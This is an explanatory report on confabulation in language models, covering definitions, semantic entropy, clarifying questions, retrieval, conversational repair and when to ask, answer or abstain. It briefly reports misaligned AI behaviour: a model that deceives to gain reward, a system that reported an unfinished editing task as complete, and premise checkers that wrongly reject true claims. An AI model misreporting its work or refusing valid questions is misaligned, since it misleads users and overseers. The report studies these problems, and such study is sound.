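# Clarifying questions, retrieved context and conversational repair as ways to reduce confabulation in language models

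## What confabulation is, and what it means to ground a conversation

Chatbots and digital assistants run on large language models, which write text by predicting the likely next word or part of a word, one at a time. They can produce a fluent answer even when the model lacks the facts or the question leaves out information needed to answer it, so a reply can sound certain but have no basis. Many researchers call such replies confabulations, a term they borrowed from psychiatry.

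Suppose a traveller has booked a train and a hotel through the same company. She asks the company's chat assistant how late she can cancel and still get her money back. The assistant replies that she can cancel free of charge until 24 hours before departure. She writes back that she meant the hotel.

Her question was underspecified, meaning it left out a detail that the answer depends on. The model guessed that detail without indicating that it was a guess. It may also have guessed the 24-hour figure, since many tickets have a similar deadline and a model can produce a typical number without access to the terms of this booking.

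Three remedies apply to an exchange like this. The assistant could have asked a clarifying question, "The train or the hotel?", to get information that only the user has. It could have looked up the terms and answered from them. The usual technique for this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. After the user's correction, the assistant could also repair the misreading by dropping the assumption about the train, along with anything built on it, and answering again. When none of these is possible, the assistant can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

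### A word from the clinic

The philosopher Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, traces "confabulation" to the Latin *fabula*, a story. In medicine the word covers false memories that a patient reports with no intent to deceive. The neuropsychologist Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, calls this "honest lying" and prints an interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal lobe damage. HW had been married for more than 30 years but said it had been about four months. He also said, correctly, that he had four children, and gave the eldest's age as 32. When the interviewer asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, HW answered, "They're adopted."

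Moscovitch classes HW's answer of four months as a primary confabulation, a sincere reply to a plain question, and the adoption story as a secondary one, which reconciles that answer with the grown children. Moscovitch argues that confabulation comes from a fault in retrieval, in which the search of memory turns up something wrong and the checking that would normally catch it fails. An older theory, which Moscovitch traces to Bonhoeffer in 1901, holds that patients confabulate to cover gaps in memory. That fits the adoption story but does not explain why HW first said four months. The clinical reference work StatPearls gives the simplest form of the pattern, a patient who cannot name the forty-fourth US president and offers a wrong name when the right reply would have been "I don't know".

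Writers on language models first borrowed a different clinical term, hallucination. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, object that a hallucination is a false perception and that a text model perceives nothing. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness and does not imply malice. Models resemble confabulating patients only in outward behaviour. De Boer and colleagues stress that a model has no memories of its own life to lose and no conscious self to protect; it continues text in a statistically likely way. They list vague or ambiguous prompts among the conditions that bring on these errors, because such prompts lead a model to fill in details, such as the traveller's train, from patterns in its training data.

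Readers can rarely spot these errors from the style. Sui and colleagues used a classifier to score 10,000 fabricated ChatGPT replies and their truthful counterparts from 0 to 1 on how story-like they were. The fabrications averaged 0.655 and the truthful replies 0.638, a real difference across thousands of texts but far too small to help anyone judge a single answer.

### Two technical definitions that conflict

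Two research papers, both with the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal among their authors, give the word precise and incompatible meanings.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the term "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with something irrelevant, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in a model's choice of words. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given the same instructions sometimes names the correct mutant form of the protein KRAS (G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). The definition excludes errors that arise when a model repeats a common misconception from its training data, deceives in pursuit of a reward, or fails systematically at some kind of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues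 hold that these errors have different causes and that grouping them under one label is unhelpful.

Their test follows from the definition. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups: −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the probability. In the simplest version, which just counts answers, ten samples with one meaning give an entropy of zero, ten split evenly between two meanings give about 0.69, and ten different meanings give about 2.3. Without grouping by meaning, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (OATML, 2024), the group's plain-language account, says that about five samples are enough. It also warns that the method will miss any falsehood a model has learned thoroughly, since answers that are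 all wrong in the same way have low entropy.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a wrong answer that the model gives without any sign of doubt. They then apply a re-elicitation test. They vary the wording, the instructions or the sampling settings, without changing the question's meaning or adding a hint, and see whether the model ever gets it right. A question that the model answered wrongly at first receives one of three labels.

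- Semantic illusion: at least one variant brings out the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no variant brings out the correct answer, but at least one brings out an admission of doubt.
- Confabulation: every variant brings out a confident wrong answer.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a well-known psychology experiment. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The wording of the question leads them to overlook what they know. A confabulation, in this scheme, suggests that the knowledge is missing or out of reach. Kim and colleagues report that existing methods correct confabulations far less often than they correct semantic illusions.

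The test can show that a model has a fact, but it can't prove that the model lacks one, because an eleventh paraphrase may succeed where ten failed. Later failures don't cancel a correct answer, so Kim and colleagues read the confabulation rate as an upper bound on missing knowledge, though in their trials the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases. The labels also depend heavily on the instructions. With two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 36% of the initially wrong answers counted as confabulations when every prompt simply asked for an answer. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%, almost entirely because the models expressed uncertainty in cases that had previously counted as confabulations.

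The two definitions agree on one sort of error and part on others:

| What happens when someone asks again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always wrong, with a different answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong, with the same answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
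| Never right, but sometimes openly unsure | No separate category | Expressed uncertainty |

The sotorasib answers are in the top row, so the example Farquhar and colleagues chose to illustrate confabulation does not count as one under the later definition. Other papers also differ in how they use the term. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* keeps the earlier sense, in which confabulations are answers that contradict one another across repeated samples. De Boer and colleagues count the Moses error as a confabulation and exclude errors that a model learned from false training data. Kim and colleagues disagree on both points. Anyone comparing published confabulation rates has to check which sense each paper uses.

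Neither definition fits the traveller's case, because both require a question with a known correct answer, and hers had none until she said which booking she meant. From here on, confabulation therefore means a confident statement that neither the evidence, the supplied text nor the user's words support. This is close to the definition Bortolotti prefers for people. She argues that confabulation is defined by lack of support, not falsehood, because someone with no access to the evidence may still be right by accident. If the traveller had meant the train, the assistant's guess would have been correct but still unsupported. Most experiments count a smaller unit, the unsupported claim, which is a single statement in an answer for which a checker can find no backing in any source or in the context. Many others count only wrong answers, so they miss lucky guesses.

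### Common ground

The guess about the train was also a kind of failure that psychologists of language have studied for decades. People begin a conversation with some common ground, the things they take to be mutually understood, and add to it as they talk. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues against the view that uttering a sentence automatically adds its content to the common ground. For example, Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob then have different beliefs about what has joined their common ground, and they continue the conversation from different starting points.

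A contribution therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker offers an utterance, and in the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the partner has understood well enough "for current purposes", a standard that Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. The criterion is stricter when more is at stake. In an example from *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), a listener repeats a book's identification number back to the speaker and waits for a "yes", a check that would be out of place in casual gossip.

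Clark and Brennan also give an example of a good check. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states for a listener, who may not have noticed the utterance, may have noticed it, may have heard it correctly, or may have understood it. Barbara has understood the first part of the question and has heard the end but not understood it, so she asks about only that part, which shows Alan exactly where the difficulty is.

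Even when nothing is wrong, people look for positive evidence that they have been understood. This evidence may be a nod, an "uh huh" or continued attention. Often it is the next turn, because an answer shows how its speaker understood the question. Treating the next turn as evidence prevents an endless series in which every acknowledgment needs its own acknowledgment.

Clark and Brennan argue that people in a conversation minimise the combined work they do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. A speaker will often offer a rough version and let the partner help, since composing a flawless one would take longer. A user who types a short, vague question is arguably doing the same, and this fails only if the other side never helps to clarify it. Brennan points out in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people confirm understanding in larger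 chunks when they write email or letters than when they talk face to face, because each exchange of turns takes more effort.

Early chat models did little of this grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the opening of real conversations and asked it to write the expert's next message. In emotional-support chats, the human helpers asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages and the model never did. In language lessons, the figures were 3.8% for the teachers and 0.6% for the model. These results are for a model several generations old and don't measure accuracy. The finding that even people whose job is to understand someone else rarely ask such questions may last longer. Shaikh and colleagues also distinguish clarifying questions from follow-ups, which take the last message as understood and ask for more. They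 borrow a test in which a question is probably a clarification if "OK" sounds odd in front of it.

The word "grounding" has a second meaning in work on language models. When de Boer and colleagues write that retrieval strengthens grounding, they mean that it ties an answer to external documents. This report calls that grounding in sources, whether the text is retrieved or supplied, and uses conversational grounding to mean establishing common ground by acknowledging, checking, asking and correcting. The traveller's assistant could have quoted the train operator's terms word for word, with a citation, and still have answered a question she did not ask. It could also have established that she meant the hotel and then made up the deadline.

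### Repair

Conversation analysts use "repair" to mean how speakers deal with problems of hearing, understanding or speaking. The word, turn or assumption that causes a misunderstanding is called the trouble source. Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks showed in 1977 that repairs follow the order in which the participants get a chance to make them. Clark and Schaefer illustrate this with a recorded exchange about a man named Norman.

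In turn 1, A begins with "is it", breaks off, and asks B "how much does Norman get off", which is already one repair. In turn 2, B says "pardon". In turn 3, A repeats the question, and in turn 4, B answers that Norman gets only Friday and Monday. This is second-position repair. B, the person addressed, starts it in the turn right after the trouble source, and A carries it out.

Clark and Schaefer imagine a different turn 2, in which B replies "about six hundred pounds a month", as if the question had been about money. B hasn't noticed the misunderstanding, but A can recognize it from the reply. In turn 3, A can say something like "No, I mean how much time", and in turn 4, B can answer the question A meant. This is third-position repair, in which the first speaker corrects a misunderstanding after the other person's reply has revealed it.

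In both versions A fixes A's own words, as people generally prefer. Clark and Brennan cite the 1977 study for this preference and explain it by effort, since a repair by the listener usually takes extra turns and needs the speaker's agreement anyway. The versions differ in who has to notice the problem. Second-position repair works only if the listener can tell that something is unclear. For a language model, this repair is the clarifying question, and the model has to detect its own uncertainty about what the user meant. Third-position repair relies instead on the speaker, who has to detect the misunderstanding from the reply alone.

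Schegloff (1992) called third position "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity in conversation", where intersubjectivity means shared understanding (quoted in Bensen, 2026, *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*). If A lets the wrong answer pass, both speakers will probably go on building on it. The traveller caught the error because the assistant wrote "before departure", a phrase that doesn't fit a hotel. If the assistant had written only "up to 24 hours before", she would have had nothing to object to and might have missed the hotel's real deadline.

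### Coverage and selective risk

A system that asks or abstains gives fewer immediate answers, so an error count alone cannot show whether it has improved. Two figures together can. Coverage is the share of requests that a system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answered requests that it answers wrongly. Take 100 questions and a model that would get 30 of them wrong if it answered them all:

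- It answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong: coverage 100%, selective risk 30%.
- It declines 20, answers 80 and gets 16 wrong: coverage 80%, selective risk 20%.
- It declines 60, answers 40 and gets 2 wrong: coverage 40%, selective risk 5%.

The number of correct answers falls from 70 to 64 and then to 38. The first step loses only 6 correct answers, because the model would have got 14 of the 20 declined questions wrong. The second step avoids another 14 errors but loses 26 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. A model that guesses at everything will always score better on a test that counts only correct answers.

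Farquhar and colleagues report a related quantity, rejection accuracy, which is the share of correct answers among the questions that remain after a system refuses the most doubtful ones. It equals one minus the selective risk. They average it over many cut-off points, so a high score reflects how well a method ranks questions by uncertainty rather than one lucky threshold.

The effect of clarifying questions on coverage depends on how a tester scores them. When an assistant asks a traveller, "The train or the hotel?", a tester who scores each message separately counts the request as unanswered, so coverage falls. Coverage doesn't fall if the tester scores the whole conversation, because the traveller replies "the hotel" and the assistant then answers, though this takes one more turn.

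## How to tell what is missing: a detail, a fact or a valid premise

The right remedy depends on what is missing and on who or what can supply it. If a traveller asks for a cancellation deadline without saying which booking she means, the model can ask whether she means the train or the hotel, because she knows. But it would not help to ask her for the hotel's deadline, since that is what she wants to find out.

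| What has gone wrong | Example | What can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The question lacks a detail | "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", with no film specified | A question to the user |
| The model lacks a fact | The same question about the 1967 film, put to a model that doesn't know the cast | Retrieval, or abstention if retrieval finds nothing |
| The question assumes something false | "Who is the king of France now?" | Saying that France has no king |
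| The model has misread the user | An answer about the train when the user meant the hotel | Repair |

Saying what is wrong with the question is also the right response to a mathematics problem that has no solution.

### Why the wrong remedy fails

The snake question comes from *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026). Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson in 2016. A search could return a page about just one of the films, and a model answering from that page would appear to have resolved the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries for which annotators listed the possible readings. Adding Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions, but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous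 ones. It also made the models less likely to ask what the user meant. Even without the passages, the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

Asking the user a clarifying question helps little when the model lacks the fact it needs to answer. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave models AmbigQA questions with the ambiguity already removed, as if the user had clarified them perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, while the smaller Qwen3 8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. About four in ten of the questions had only one reading originally, which reduces both gains, but Qwen3 clearly lacked many of the answers whichever reading it was given.

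A clarifying question can itself be a confabulation. Baan and colleagues had models examine ten of their own sampled answers before replying. When the samples named different actors for the same film character, a model sometimes invented other adaptations of the film to explain the disagreement. If it then asked the user which adaptation they meant, the options would include films that don't exist.

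Clarifying questions and retrieval can both make matters worse when the user's question rests on a false premise. If a user asks for the name of the king of France, asking whether they want his first name or his full title implies that France has a king. A search will return pages about past kings, and a model told to answer from those pages may give one of those kings as the answer.

A model can misread even a complete question, and someone has to notice the misreading before repair can begin. In *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap*, Chen and Kristensson (2026) asked 24 people in virtual-reality headsets to edit three-dimensional scenes by talking to a system built on GPT-5.2. They define a confabulation as any edit that conflicts with the instruction or with common sense. Participants readily spotted overlapping furniture but often missed edits based on a misreading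 of their instructions. The model's confident messages hid some failures, for example by reporting a task as complete when it was not. Retrieving more text would not have exposed those errors, and nothing would prompt a model to ask about a misreading it had not detected.

### Whether the user can supply it

*PassiveQA* (2026) turns part of this diagnosis into a rule. It counts the details needed to answer a question and computes the missing share:

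*I* = missing / (known + missing)

"Known" covers anything in the question or the retrieved text. A question that supplies three of four needed details scores 1/4. The system answers when *I* is close to 0. It asks when *I* lies between 0 and 1 and the user could plausibly supply what is missing. It abstains when *I* is close to 1 or when the user could not help.

The number of missing details doesn't show whether a model should ask or abstain. The traveller's question lacks one detail if the model doesn't know which booking she meant, and also lacks one if it doesn't know the hotel's deadline, but she can supply only the first. *Asking What Matters* (2026) makes the same point about programming assistants, with the example of asking an ordinary user about the internal state of a cache manager. The rule also has no separate action for correcting a false premise.

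Baan and colleagues give a stricter list of conditions under which a clarifying question is worthwhile:

- A direct answer would have been wrong.
- The question is relevant, and the user can answer it.
- The model could not have reached the right answer without the user's reply, for instance by retrieval.
- The model has the facts it needs once it gets the reply.

In their experiments, models often met the first condition but not the last.

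The diagnosis also depends on the model. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model can produce. For the snake question, world ambiguity is at least two. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has a model ambiguity of one, so its answers give no sign that the question is ambiguous. In their tests, larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all.

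Tang and colleagues conclude that whether to answer, ask or abstain should depend on what the model can produce. That makes sense for the model, which can't offer a choice between films it has no information about. But if the user meant the 1967 film, "Scarlett Johansson" is wrong, and she can't tell why from the reply. "Scarlett Johansson, in the 2016 film" would at least let her see the assumption. When the model is missing a fact, its answers may not show that the question is missing a detail, so a method that looks for ambiguity only in those answers will overlook such cases.

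### What models do when a detail is missing

An experimenter has to keep the rest of a question the same to measure the effect of a missing detail. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, posed each of 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without its referent, the person or thing it is about. A question about the tribe of which Geronimo was a chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The expected answer stayed the same.

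Seventy-eight of the questions covered general knowledge, and 64 came from specialist or deliberately tricky sets, mainly on medicine and popular misconceptions. Five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, answered both versions: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Sadi and colleagues preregistered the study by publicly filing their predictions and analysis plan before scoring any reply.

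One prediction was that models would be wrong at least 15 percentage points more often on specialist questions without a referent than on general questions in full. The gap was 38.2 points (67.2% against 28.9%). That comparison changes two things at once, however, and the specialist questions were harder in either form. The paired versions isolate the effect of the missing referent:

| Outcome | Question in full | Without its referent |
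|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification request or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Without the referent, wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all prompts, but selective risk, the share of answered prompts that the models got wrong, rose by 13 points. The models answered 698 of the 710 full prompts and got 273 wrong. Without the referent, they answered 471 and got 245 wrong, so answers fell by a third but errors by only a tenth.

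New errors nearly offset those the models avoided by asking or refusing. Based on the published counts, the models asked or refused on about 106 prompts that they had answered wrongly when the question was complete. But among the 469 pairs in which a model answered both versions, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, a net increase of 77 errors. Asking or refusing also replaced about 123 answers that had been correct for the complete question.

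Within those 469 pairs, the error rate rose from about 36% to 52%, so the 13-point rise somewhat understates the effect of guessing. After adjusting for question difficulty, Sadi and colleagues estimate that losing the referent multiplied the odds of an error on a given question by about four (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 6.1). The effect varied by model, with the error rate rising from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, although all five models asked or refused at similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9%.

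The wording of the answers gave users little warning of errors. Across complete and incomplete questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64.0% compared with 40.2%). But models hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that context was missing.

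The scoring also misses lucky guesses. A model that silently assumed the chief was Geronimo and answered "Apache" would get full marks.

The finding that models ask for clarification or refuse a third of the time depended on a late correction to the labels. The two raters agreed about correctness 92.5% of the time on a sample they both scored, but both had marked pure requests for clarification as wrong answers. Before the analysis, Sadi and colleagues used an AI system to help review 468 replies that contained language of clarification or refusal, and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to incomplete questions. The only other abstention on an incomplete question was a reply that hit the length limit without producing any text, so the original labels would have put the rate close to zero. An earlier release of the study reported figures from before the relabelling.

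The results come from non-proprietary models using little or no reasoning. Sadi and colleagues set reasoning to the lowest available level for three of them and switched it off for the two Gemma models. They also told all of them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged the models from asking questions.

Some test questions could still be answered without the referent because the remaining wording strongly suggested one answer, so the average probably understates the harm when the missing detail is essential. Another 14 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, so even the full versions were unanswerable. With those 14 excluded, removing the referent raised selective risk from 34.1% to 48.8%, an increase similar to that for the full set.

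### How much a clearer question could recover

*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, finds the same pattern but can't establish the cause. It covers 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets. GPT-4o labelled each query for 17 features, such as negation, nested clauses and lack of specificity, and then answered six paraphrases of it. A query counted as safe if all six answers passed a comparison with the reference answer, borderline if one to three failed, and risky if four or more did.

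Queries that lacked specificity had 2.38 times the odds of falling into a riskier category, the strongest link to higher risk of any feature. That figure doesn't adjust for the dataset a query came from, and risk varied widely between datasets. In datasets that gave GPT-4o a passage to answer from, 8.0% of queries were risky, compared with 44.5% of open-ended queries without a passage. When Watson and colleagues compared queries that were similar in dataset and other features, those lacking specificity were still about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky.

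Such matching can balance only what the researchers recorded. Vague questions might also concern more obscure subjects, in which case adding a detail would help by less than the 20-point difference. An answer that is correct on a different reading of the question can also be marked wrong when it is scored against a single reference answer. For these reasons, Watson and colleagues present their results as associations. The paired design of Sadi and colleagues rules out differences in subject as an explanation, but it uses far fewer questions, and the researchers made the omissions themselves.

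Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, instead added missing details to existing questions. The question in their title doesn't specify the championship, the year or how to measure wealth. The reference answer is Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer of Leicester City was marked wrong, although "the Championship" is the name of English football's second division, where Leicester has played.

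A small model, Qwen3-4B, classified questions from four widely used test sets as fully specified or underspecified. It labelled 15.9% of questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA as underspecified, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. These shares are rough, since the model agreed with expert labels on only 77% of the 150 questions checked.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions, and each model answered the other's rewrites. The rewriters saw the reference answer and the classifier's reasons. The scores below average two AI judgments of how well each answer matched the reference:

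| Source of the underspecified questions | GPT-4o, before and after rewriting | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 58.0% → 73.4% | 54.9% → 68.1% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.2% → 61.3% | 45.3% → 60.5% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3% → 92.8% | 84.3% → 87.6% |
| FRAMES | 27.2% → 51.5% | 42.0% → 54.6% |

Huang and colleagues call this an upper bound on the benefit of removing underspecification. A real assistant would have to notice the gap, ask about the right detail and get a usable reply, all without seeing the answer first. But the bound is not strict, because the classifier still flagged more than an eighth of the rewritten questions in every set.

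Some of the gain may also have come from supplying facts. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The question clearly refers to Liszt's father, but the classifier called it underspecified because accounts of his death differ. The person asking could hardly resolve that, and a rewrite that named the disease would supply a fact the model would otherwise have to retrieve. Huang and colleagues found that the rewrites shared few words with the reference answers, but that check would not catch this kind of help.

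The search queries probably give the better estimate, which is a gain of 13 to 15 points on the underspecified questions alone. Even after rewriting, both models scored only a little over 50% on FRAMES. Many of the remaining errors were probably due to missing knowledge, which asking the user would not have supplied.

### When the premise is false

Most questions take something for granted. In Watson and colleagues' labels, 87% of queries had a presupposition, and this feature had almost no link to risk. The harm comes from false presuppositions, which are a minority. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false presupposition in about 13 of them. The share could be higher in fields such as medicine or law, where people asking for help often know less.

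Models can miss false premises while appearing reliable on ordinary questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model running on the user's own device confabulated on 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as those about things that don't exist, but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. A comparable Gemma model confabulated on 26.4% of the false-premise questions and a Llama model on 12.7%, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure.

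Extra reasoning helps models challenge false premises a little. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. Models with reasoning switched on still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. For the most insistent queries the range was 37% to 70%, although a model that writes a one-sided article on demand may be following instructions rather than missing the error.

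Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two of the models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before supporting the claim.

These tests cover models available in December 2025, and model behaviour was already changing. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports on a benchmark of nonsensical requests. Until the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted at least half of these requests. By the end of that year, new Claude models challenged more than 70% of them.

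A model can also challenge premises that are true. The usual way to catch false premises is to have the model list the assumptions in a question, check each one and then answer. Wang and colleagues found that methods that caught more false premises generally rejected more true ones as well. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93.7% of the false premises in one synthetic test but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones.

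If those rates held for 1,000 real questions with one premise each, and 130 of those premises were false, the model would correctly object to about 122 questions and wrongly object to about 206, so most of its objections would be mistaken. When Wang and colleagues weighted their own scores by the same 13% share, simply answering the question scored higher than every method designed to detect false premises.

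They trace the problem to the fact-checking step, which tends to reject whatever it can't verify. Retrieval doesn't always help. In the same synthetic test, Llama 3 8B accepted 22.7% of true premises with no retrieved text, 44.3% with the four most relevant passages, and 12.7% with every available passage. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse with four passages than with none.

An unverified premise is a missing fact until evidence shows it is false. If a search finds nothing either way, the assistant can say it couldn't confirm the premise and ask the user where it came from. The assistant should tell the user a premise is wrong only when it has found evidence against it.

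## How to decide between asking and answering

A missing detail does not always justify a question. The traveller would rather say which booking she means than miss the hotel's deadline, but an assistant that questioned every message would soon annoy her. In decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

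### What a question is worth

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer −2 and no answer 0, and each question the model asks subtracts 0.2 for her time and effort. Her message has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The model answers correctly 90% of the time if it has the right reading and is always wrong otherwise.

- Answering at once succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it is worth 0.54 − (0.46 × 2) = −0.38.
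- Asking first settles the reading, so it is worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 2) − 0.2 = 0.50.
- Abstaining is worth 0.

The model should ask unless the more likely reading has a probability above about 0.93, in which case it should answer at once. Between 0.74 and 0.93, guessing is better than not answering, but asking is still the best choice.

As the penalty for a wrong answer rises, asking becomes the best choice at first, and then abstaining does. With a penalty of 5, asking is still worth 0.20, and guessing is better only if the guessed reading has more than about a 0.96 probability of being right. With a penalty of 10, asking is worth −0.30, so abstaining is better, because the model is wrong too often even when it has the right reading.

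A clarifying question can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −2, abstaining scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.2. If the model is right only 30% of the time even when it knows what the user meant, asking and then answering has an expected score of 0.3 − (0.7 × 2) − 0.2 = −1.3, so abstaining is best. Asking becomes better than abstaining only if retrieval or a better model can raise that 30% above about 73%.

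The example also assumes that every user gives a usable reply. If only half do and the model abstains for the rest, asking is worth 0.15 instead of 0.50.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this reasoning into a general rule. Let *V* be the expected value of the best action available, given what the model believes. The value of a question *q* is then the average of *V* over the possible replies *y*, minus *V* now:

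VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(after *y*) − *V*(now)

The model subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it acts without asking. In the example, *V* is 0 before the question, because abstaining is better than guessing, and 0.7 after the reply. The question is therefore worth 0.7, or 0.5 after subtracting the penalty of 0.2.

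By this measure, a question has no value if no reply would change what the model does. If the train and the hotel had the same deadline, the assistant would gain nothing by asking which one the traveller meant. Information gain, a common alternative, would still give the question a positive score because the reply would reduce uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares a system that follows the value rule with a variant that maximizes information gain. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow something similar to the value rule, asking when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do with full information.

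To apply the rule, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assign probabilities to the user's possible goals, predict the replies to a set of closed questions, and revise the probabilities for each reply. The tasks were guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives Gemini's average score, after question costs, in a guessing game that combined animals and diseases:

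| Cost per question | Value rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The rule calls for a question only when the expected gain is positive, so with accurate probabilities it should do at least as well on average as never asking. The loss in the last row suggests that Gemini's estimates of how much its questions would help were too high. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

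Models that don't follow such a rule can ask at the wrong times. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes a shopping game in which a customer refers to an item and the assistant must identify it from a list of the items that fit. A correct choice scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The researchers gave an older small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the list and told it to respond as a shopping assistant, without saying that it had to identify the item. It asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the cases that needed one. Its average score was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for never asking. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart.

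A good policy for this game is simply to ask while more than one item fits. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained a small decision module by reinforcement learning, and after training it followed that policy in over 99% of its decisions. But the game supplies the list of candidates, and its scripted customer always replies accurately. In an ordinary conversation, the model has to work out the possible readings and their probabilities itself.

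### Estimating the probabilities

The decision depends on the probability that the model has interpreted the question correctly and the probability that, if so, it will answer correctly. Many methods start from semantic entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group of answers with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect confabulations. Two answers are grouped together if each implies the other in the context of the question. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers and 0.33 if the two versions of "Paris" are grouped.

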